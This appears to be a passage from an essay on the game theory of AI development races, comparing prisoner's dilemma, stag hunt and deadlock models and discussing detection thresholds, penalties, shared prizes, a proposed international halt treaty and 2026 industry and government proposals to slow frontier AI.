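In the calculations so far, we assumed that the rival has a fixed chance of finishing the project if we stay out. But the rival's analysts are also trying to guess what we will do. To see where both sides' reasoning leads, we need game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

A game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. An option is a dominant strategy if it gives a player the best payoff whatever the other player does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

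Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than go to their favourites alone. Neither has a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria, one at each shop. Either arrangement would last, but game theory doesn't predict which one the friends will end up with.

### Three games

In the tables below, the first number is our payoff and the second is the rival's.

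Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, gives a nuclear version in which building bombs lowers a country's payoff by 1, and if only one country has them, it can take 2 from the other.

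| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| We build | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building is a dominant strategy for each country. If the other country doesn't build, building yields 1 instead of 0, and if the other does build, it yields −1 instead of −2. Both countries therefore build and end up with −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

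The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will keep hunting the stag. The same post models the decision to fire nuclear weapons as a stag hunt, assuming that a country can always retaliate but does less damage if the enemy has struck it first.

| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
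| We strike | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Here we should refrain if the rival refrains and strike if the rival strikes, so peace and war are both equilibria. Peace is better for both countries, and the only reason to break it is fear that the other country is about to strike.

In a deadlock, both sides race, and both prefer this to neither racing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives an example involving AI systems that design their own, more capable successors. Starting such a process is worth 1 to the side that starts it, and each process does expected damage of 1/4 to each side.

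| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0, 0 | −1/4, 3/4 |
| We go ahead | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, going ahead is each player's best choice whatever the other does, but both players now prefer the race to mutual restraint. People who bear the risk without sharing the benefits may prefer restraint, but the table doesn't include their payoffs.

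The right advice depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's promise to hold back is useless unless there is a penalty for breaking it. In a stag hunt, the promise only has to be believable. In a deadlock, neither side wants such a promise, because each would rather that both race than that both hold back.

### Whether the dangers add up

Conitzer's example can be any of these games. Suppose each project is worth 1 to its builder and does expected damage r to each side. If the damages add up, two projects do 2r of damage to each side. The game is a deadlock when r is below 1/2 and a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, a project harms its own builder more than it helps, so holding back is the dominant strategy.

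But the damages from two projects may not add together. Perhaps AI systems of this kind always end in disaster or never do, and we don't know which. A second project then adds no danger, and the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. It is a deadlock when r is below 1 and a stag hunt when r is above 1. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these two assumptions, so the table includes a middle case.

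| Expected damage from one project | Second project adds as much again | Second adds half as much | Second adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
| 1.5 | Holding back is dominant | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 3 | Holding back is dominant | Holding back is dominant | Stag hunt |

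In this model, a race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the damage from one project is less than the project is worth to its builder, and the damage from two projects is more than that. People who agree about how dangerous the technology is can still disagree about which game the race is, because they may disagree about whether our project would fail for the same reasons as the rival's.

### The switch point

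The August post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, applies this kind of analysis to a race for superintelligence. It assumes that winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and doom, in which the winner loses control of its AI, is worth −D to both sides. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Let q be the probability of doom if one or both sides build. Our payoffs are then as follows.

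| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| We build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival builds, we do better by building too, because we face the same risk of doom either way and at least have a chance of winning. If the rival holds back, building pays only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD. So mutual restraint is stable once

q > W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this switch point and a stag hunt above it. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the switch point is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Someone who accepts Sam Altman's old figure of 2% would have to think doom is at least 49 times as bad as winning is good for the game to be a stag hunt.

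The post partly replied to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence couldn't work unless the probability of doom was well over 50%. Ash worried that the other side might build a safe superintelligence in secret, and "They win and you lose." But how bad losing is doesn't affect the switch point, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause is comparing building alone with nobody building, and it doesn't lose to anyone in either case.

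The switch point equals the break-even risk that the treatment argument gives for a builder with no competitor. With the figures from Bostrom's main example, both are 97%, so a leader who accepts those figures would break a mutual pause at almost any risk. But if everyone would share the cure, even the loser would prefer the race to mutual restraint, which makes the race a deadlock instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

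The model also assumes that racing makes nobody careless. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a lone builder runs a 20% risk of doom. If our entry would raise that risk above 29%, holding back is dominant, meaning it is better whether or not the rival builds. The claim that the rival will build anyway then no longer supports building.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, even though they accept most of the assumptions behind the case for racing. They assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, and that governments are rational and mainly want to survive. But they argue that losing control of a machine able to defeat a superpower's army would be extremely dangerous, and that racing to build it carries the same risks of war and of dictatorship at home that Rendall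 and colleagues describe. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds it, and should build it only if it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

A state could race anyway. In one example, the United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If it could lower its estimate of the chance that China would build to below 10%, it would do better to hold back. Because it wouldn't need to be certain, even inspections that were far from perfect could be good enough.

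The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let a be what we lose by building when the rival holds back, and let b be what we lose by holding back when the rival builds. Holding back is the better bet if the rival holds back with probability greater than b/(a + b). The table applies this rule to the August post's model, assuming doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Risk of doom | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is five times as bad |
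|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Ash was right to worry about losing, although how bad losing would be doesn't affect the switch point. Bitter enemies can easily end up racing even in a stag hunt, because each needs more confidence that the other will hold back. At a 20% risk, a country that would find defeat five times as bad as victory is good needs to be 71% confident of its rival's restraint, instead of 44%, before holding back itself.

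The kind of game depends on how much danger the leaders perceive. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a president who puts the risk of doom at 20% is in a stag hunt, while a rival who puts it at 1% thinks building is the best choice whatever the president does. The rival will build, and the president will too after realising this. For both sides to hold back, each has to believe in the danger and know that the other does. The heads of several Western AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk, but it is much harder to tell what the Chinese leadership thinks.

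### Racing over speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race that one of two countries is certain to win. Each country chooses only whether to keep to the normal pace or accelerate. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. At equal speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from the extra danger.

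If the rival accelerates, we will pay c whatever we do, so we gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating brings the same gain but also costs us c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. (Abraham and colleagues call the stag hunt a coordination game.) For example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 25% chance against one that does. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the extra danger costs 15, both countries accelerate. If it costs 25, a normal pace is stable as well.

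By the report's own formula, cooperation becomes more stable in this example once the perceived costs exceed 20. The report's summary puts the threshold at the full first-mover advantage, which is 80. The formula's threshold is lower because accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning only from 50% to 75%, and that increase is worth a quarter of the advantage. The threshold can never be more than half the advantage, because accelerating can at most raise the chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

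This model needs a different measure of danger than the one in the August post. Since somebody will build the technology anyway, c includes only the risk that haste adds. On this model, a person who expects a 20% chance of disaster at any speed has no reason to want a slower race.

Countries can also change speed during the race. In the example where haste brings a loss of 15, suppose each country keeps to the normal pace until the other speeds up, then speeds up for good. The country that speeds up first gets its extra 20 only if artificial general intelligence arrives before the rival responds. If the chance of that is 10%, it gains 2 on average but loses 15, because the project will now end in haste. Ignoring any profits along the way, restraint is stable as long as that chance is below 75%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as artificial general intelligence gets closer,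 or if the rival is slow to notice.

Repeating the game doesn't always help rivals cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game made the competition worse, as did adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Root found that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model included a cumulative risk to everyone's existence.

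### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan's model, which produced the saviour premium, seems to show the opposite. In its simplest version, where both sides are equally careful, Tan concludes that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not slow a race, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deploying an AI costs 1, the prize for deploying first is 5, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 50. The player who deploys first, the leader, can expect

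0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −7.

The follower gets no prize and pays no cost of deployment, but suffers the same catastrophe if the leader's AI goes wrong, and so can expect

−0.2 × 50 = −10.

Leading is better by 3. The expected harm of 10 appears in both sums, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Leading would still be better by 3 if the harm from a catastrophe were 5,000 instead of 50. Both players therefore try to deploy first, although both expect a loss.

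Leading is better than following if the prize multiplied by the chance of safety exceeds the cost of deployment, which here means any prize above 1.25. But leading is better than a world without the AI only if the prize is above 13.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe meant a loss of 500, the region would stretch from 1.25 to about 126, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which people race at an expected loss.

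Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. If each side can retaliate, a country that waits can expect to survive, so its payoff for waiting is about 0. The worse a nuclear war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. In Tan's AI race, waiting doesn't protect us, because a mistake by either side would kill us.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Tan compares leading the race with following a rival who deploys. The stag hunt also allows for neither side deploying, which is worth 0 to both. Tan gives much the same reason for disagreeing with Abraham and colleagues, who model countries that are still choosing whether to race.

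We can put the missing option back into Tan's example. We assume that if both sides rush, each is equally likely to deploy first and only the leader bears the cost.

| Prize | We deploy and the rival holds back | The rival deploys and we hold back | Both rush | Nobody deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.2 | −10 | −10.1 | 0 | Holding back is dominant |
| 5 | −7 | −10 | −8.5 | 0 | Stag hunt |
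| 20 | 5 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 13 | −10 | 1.5 | 0 | Deadlock |

With these assumptions, the suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a stag hunt, so rational players race there only if they expect each other to. With a prize of 5, holding back has the higher expected payoff if there is more than an 18% chance that the rival will hold back too. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, a 1.5% chance is enough. A worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait unless the rival is certain to deploy, in which case the size of the catastrophe cancels out.

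This also casts doubt on Tan's prediction that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would fail to slow a race because the winner would still take everything. In a stag hunt, a warning shot could slow the race just by showing each side that the other was frightened, even if the prize stayed the same.

### How people end up in the worse equilibrium

Two sides who both fear disaster can settle into racing even when holding back is also stable. Conitzer explains why with a story about two tenants who share a house that may be made of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles. If the materials are flammable, a single candle will burn the whole house down. A tenant living there alone would never take the risk, but one whose neighbour lights candles every night loses nothing by lighting some too.

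Conitzer thinks the tenants would have reached this situation gradually. For years they lit tiny candles and nothing happened. Now the shops sell only large ones, and each tenant still expects the other to light them out of habit. AI companies may similarly expect one another to keep racing because they always have, although they formed that expectation when their systems were less dangerous. If so, the industry's record of racing is poor evidence of what each company would do if it thought the others might stop.

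Laboratory evidence suggests that people watch their opponents closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe ones. Unsafe steps paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for any player who went on to win or tie. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

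Neither raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe step. People were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so, and when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned these last comparisons, so those findings are more tentative. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a catastrophe that both sides share. Still, if people react more to an opponent's move than to a 90% chance of hurting themselves, fear of the technology alone may not restrain them.

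### More racers and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. The paper finds that more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

Extra teams also make mutual restraint harder to achieve in a stag hunt. If we are 90% confident that each rival will hold back, and they decide independently, we can be 90% confident that all of them will with one rival, 59% with five and 35% with ten. An agreement between two superpowers is therefore easier to trust than one among dozens of companies, even if each company is no less honest than the superpowers.

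The model's most surprising result is that teams take greater risks when they know more about one another. A team that learns it is a month behind knows that skipping two months of safety tests would put it in front. The leading team knows this too, so it has a reason to skip some of its own tests. If neither team had known who was ahead, each might have decided to keep its tests, because skipping them could turn out to be unnecessary or useless.

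In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden progress can also be dangerous. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, as in a stag hunt.

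Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and by 10% if they kept to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off with the slower pace once that risk exceeds 10% a year. But a firm that can hide its progress may build a long lead before the other responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

Information about a rival can do harm when teams choose their precautions once and for all, because teams that know the gap between them can work out how many precautions they need to drop. If teams can keep adjusting, the information can help, because they can respond when they see a rival cheating, and this discourages cheating.

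Roussel and colleagues examine how the gap itself affects two states that can either race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or put safety first. A state that puts safety first is slower but can still win, so it gives up less by holding back than in the August post's model, where holding back means giving up the prize. The thresholds in the table follow from their formulas for two evenly matched states and measure how bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe victory counts as 1.

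| Conditions | Racing is the only equilibrium below | Restraint is the only equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and the stronger state usually wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. Uncertainty about the technology favours restraint because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race.

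When one state is well ahead, the two states may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took equal care. Under the conditions in the table's first row, if a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader puts safety first and the other state races. The leader's advantage is large enough to absorb the delay, while the laggard has little hope of winning without racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead lets a country be careful, which is true of the leader here, but the same lead also makes its rival reckless.

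### How a rival differs from a disease

In a race, each side's baseline is a forecast of what the other will do, and the threat each responds to is the other's readiness to act. By contrast, a patient's prognosis without treatment may be uncertain, but it doesn't depend on what anyone expects the patient to choose, and preparing for surgery doesn't make a tumour grow faster.

In Tan's example with a prize of 5, if each side thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will deploy, both rush to deploy, and each turns out to be right about the other. If each had put the chance at 70%, both would have held back, even with the same technology, fears and interests. So in a stag hunt, racers can create the danger they give as their reason for racing, without either being dishonest or irrational.

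That isn't true of every race. In a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, the rival would build even if it were sure that we wouldn't, so the threat is as independent of our plans as a disease would be. But a rival who is racing against us looks the same in all three games. Its laboratories are busy, its officials talk about winning, and its spies are interested in our work. To find out which game we are in, we would need to know what the rival would do if it expected us to stop, and we can't learn that by watching it race us.

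## Agreement as the alternative to racing

A doctor who recommends a drug that kills one patient in five should first check whether a safer drug would work. Similarly, parties in a dangerous race should first check whether they could agree to slow down or stop. People who justify racing by pointing to a rival often skip this check because they assume the rival would cheat. The rival might, but the temptation to cheat depends on things the parties can change, such as how likely they are to catch each other.

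### What an agreement needs

Agreement is easiest when both sides believe the race is so dangerous that each wants to hold back as long as the other does, a situation known as a stag hunt. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. (Their table seems to swap these last two figures.) Given these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

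If either side thinks the danger is small, it will want to cheat on the agreement. The other side then has to detect the cheating early enough to respond, and its response has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

### How reliable detection has to be

Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the others notice in time. If the chance of detection is d, cheating doesn't pay on average when

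d > G / (G + L).

We can take G and L from the August post's model of a race for superintelligence, again assuming that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 2% risk of doom, building alone in secret is worth G = 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8. If the rival finds out and joins the race, each side is equally likely to win, so the cheat's possible gain from victory and loss from defeat cancel out, leaving only the risk of doom, a loss of L = 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. Detection therefore has to be at least 0.8/0.98, or 82%, reliable to deter cheating. The last column adds sanctions that are as bad for the cheat as victory would have been good.

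| Risk of doom | Detection needed if the rival responds by racing | Detection needed if there are sanctions too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 45% |
| 2% | 82% | 40% |
| 5% | 53% | 26% |
| 9% | 11% | 5% |
| 10% or more | none | none |

Convincing a sceptical government that the risk is 5% instead of 1% does nearly as much good here as threatening it with severe sanctions.

Inspectors are also more likely to catch a secret project the longer it takes. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, they have a 66% chance of finding a three-year project before it succeeds, but only a 30% chance of finding a one-year project.

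Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. The problem is smallest when the forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones and is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a state could keep its military computers elsewhere. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

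Tan points out that good information about rivals' progress makes a race safer early on but may make it more dangerous near the end. A leader who can see that its rival is years behind has no need to rush. But a rival who can see that the leader is about to finish may launch an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. To reduce this danger, Tan proposes making the consequences of losing less severe.

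### Penalties and shared prizes

In Tan's example from earlier, the prize is 5, deployment costs 1, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 50. Leading is better than following by 3, because both carry the same risk of catastrophe.

A regulator could penalize the leader for an unsafe launch. Tan shows that a penalty of twice the loss from the catastrophe, or 100 here, would make a player who compares leading with following as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could pay twice the losses from global ruin. But a much smaller penalty would stop the rush in this example. Leading is better by 3, so a 20% chance of losing 15 cancels the advantage. The penalty has to offset the advantage of leading, which depends on the prize, rather than match the size of the catastrophe.

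Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, so Tan would require a deposit in advance. The company would forfeit it for launching without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. A certain loss deters more than a 20% chance of the same loss, so in the example any deposit above 3 would be enough to deter the company. The scheme depends on a certifier who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. It also works better on companies than on governments, and Tan admits that a player who expected to dominate the world might be willing to lose the deposit.

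The other approach is to give the loser part of the prize. If h is the chance that the AI is unsafe, D the harm a catastrophe does to each side and I the cost of deploying, the share that closes the suicide region is

hD / (I + 2hD).

In the example, the share is 10/21, or about 48%. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share gets to half. If we know the prize is only 5, a share of 37.5% is enough, because leading and following are then worth the same.

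Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to share the profits. Among companies in one country, courts and tax collectors could enforce it. Between superpowers it is much less convincing, because a winner powerful enough to frighten everyone else into racing could also break its promise.

### What one side can do alone

A leader can use its lead to work on safety without anyone else's agreement, but leads in AI are short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a race.

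Suppose safety work removes half the remaining risk each year. Six weeks of it would reduce a 20% risk to about 18.5%, and spending a nine-month lead over China on it would reduce the risk to about 12%. A two-year pause that everyone observed would reduce it to 5%. A careful leader can therefore lower the risk, but an agreement to pause could lower it much more.

A country can also prepare to survive a race it can neither win nor stop. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They recommend that it make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

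A country can pursue this strategy without its rival's consent, and doing so could make a later agreement easier. A country that can survive coming second needs less confidence in its rival's restraint, and the rival has less reason to cheat if winning wouldn't let it dominate. In the August post's model, if better defences halved the value of winning, mutual restraint would be stable above a risk of about 5% instead of 10%. But defences against a foreign army may be useless against a superintelligence that escapes human control, so resilience reduces the fear of losing more than it reduces the danger both sides share.

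### A treaty in detail

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. They doubt that defences can keep up with advanced AI, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be far cheaper to use than to defend against.

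The draft agreement limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

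To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 powerful Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the upper limit at half their top speed. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use and taking reports from whistleblowers.

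The most controversial part of the proposed agreement is a ban on research that would lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the ban is necessary because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a training run small enough to need no approval could, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as the largest permitted run produces now. Eventually a home computer might be enough. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them.

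Governments would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting the project by other means. Katzke and Futerman expect that they would seldom need such measures, because states that understood the danger would hold back willingly. That is plausible for the two superpowers if both come to believe in the danger. It is less plausible for the most reckless of the other countries, which a halt must also include. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

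Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and that inspectors might learn secrets. A government could abuse its new powers to watch computers and researchers, but they answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. The draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that openly broke the treaty might succeed before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give the world a decade's warning, but people would then lose many of the AI systems they use today.

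The halt would end once researchers had a several-year record of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and agreed that their methods worked. Governments would also need to control misuse and set up a single AI project under global supervision.

One part of the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need more intrusive inspections than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

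### Offers to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to start by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate among themselves, and an attempt to coordinate with China would follow. The evaluators matter most for an agreement, because they could tell each company whether its competitors were keeping their promises.

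Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported the plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The Global Times had a point about the terms. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China would be agreeing to stay behind. A government will accept restraint only if it prefers the result to a race, which is less likely if the agreement makes its inferiority permanent. The treaty that Scher and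 colleagues propose is more attractive to China in this respect, which also makes it harder to win support for it in Washington.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly can look similar. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

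The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six technology executives signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord contains no pledge to slow down, and at the signing Trump said there would probably be no second place in the race with China, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

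Two more proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei, who still opposed a pause, wanted Congress to limit the speed of AI development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could block the training, release or internal use of models that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

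Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise the limit as safeguards improve. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind their rivals.

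They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them from private code. It also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but warned that companies could easily game the measure.

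| Proposal | Who would catch a cheat | What would happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside evaluator working with each company | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's limits | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's law | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside each company | Regulators could block its models |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

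Only the last two would do much to deter a company that wanted to cheat. Amodei's law would apply to American companies but not Chinese ones, which is partly why he wants to keep the restrictions on chips.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the established laboratories would write the rules and shut others out. Companies do sometimes use safety rules this way, and Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a newcomer. But the plan would exempt smaller companies, let states impose stricter rules and leave companies open to lawsuits, which would be odd requests from a company seeking lenient rules for itself. The objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic from choosing the thresholds, but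 it doesn't show that there should be no thresholds.

Other critics want more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna calling for criminal penalties and a ban on AI that improves itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

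These events weaken the claim that nobody in the race would ever hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays without a guarantee that anyone else would, though the delays were short and both companies went on releasing new models. Governments have done much less. Amodei mentions a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. This is the kind of modest, confidence-building step that Scher and colleagues recommend starting with, but neither government has agreed to limit anything.

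### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Better design could prevent several of them. Regulators might impose paperwork that does nothing for safety. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or to a military exempt from the rules. Researchers might keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. The proposal by Scher and colleagues addresses most of these problems by including every country and restricting research and chips as well as training.

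Other items on the list concern the campaign for a pause more than the agreement itself. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. If governments ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, they may stop listening. Campaigners may become violent, or provoke the industry into uniting against safety researchers. They may also convince governments that AI is important enough to race for. These are reasons to be careful about how and when to ask for a pause, but they don't count against a pause that governments have already agreed to.

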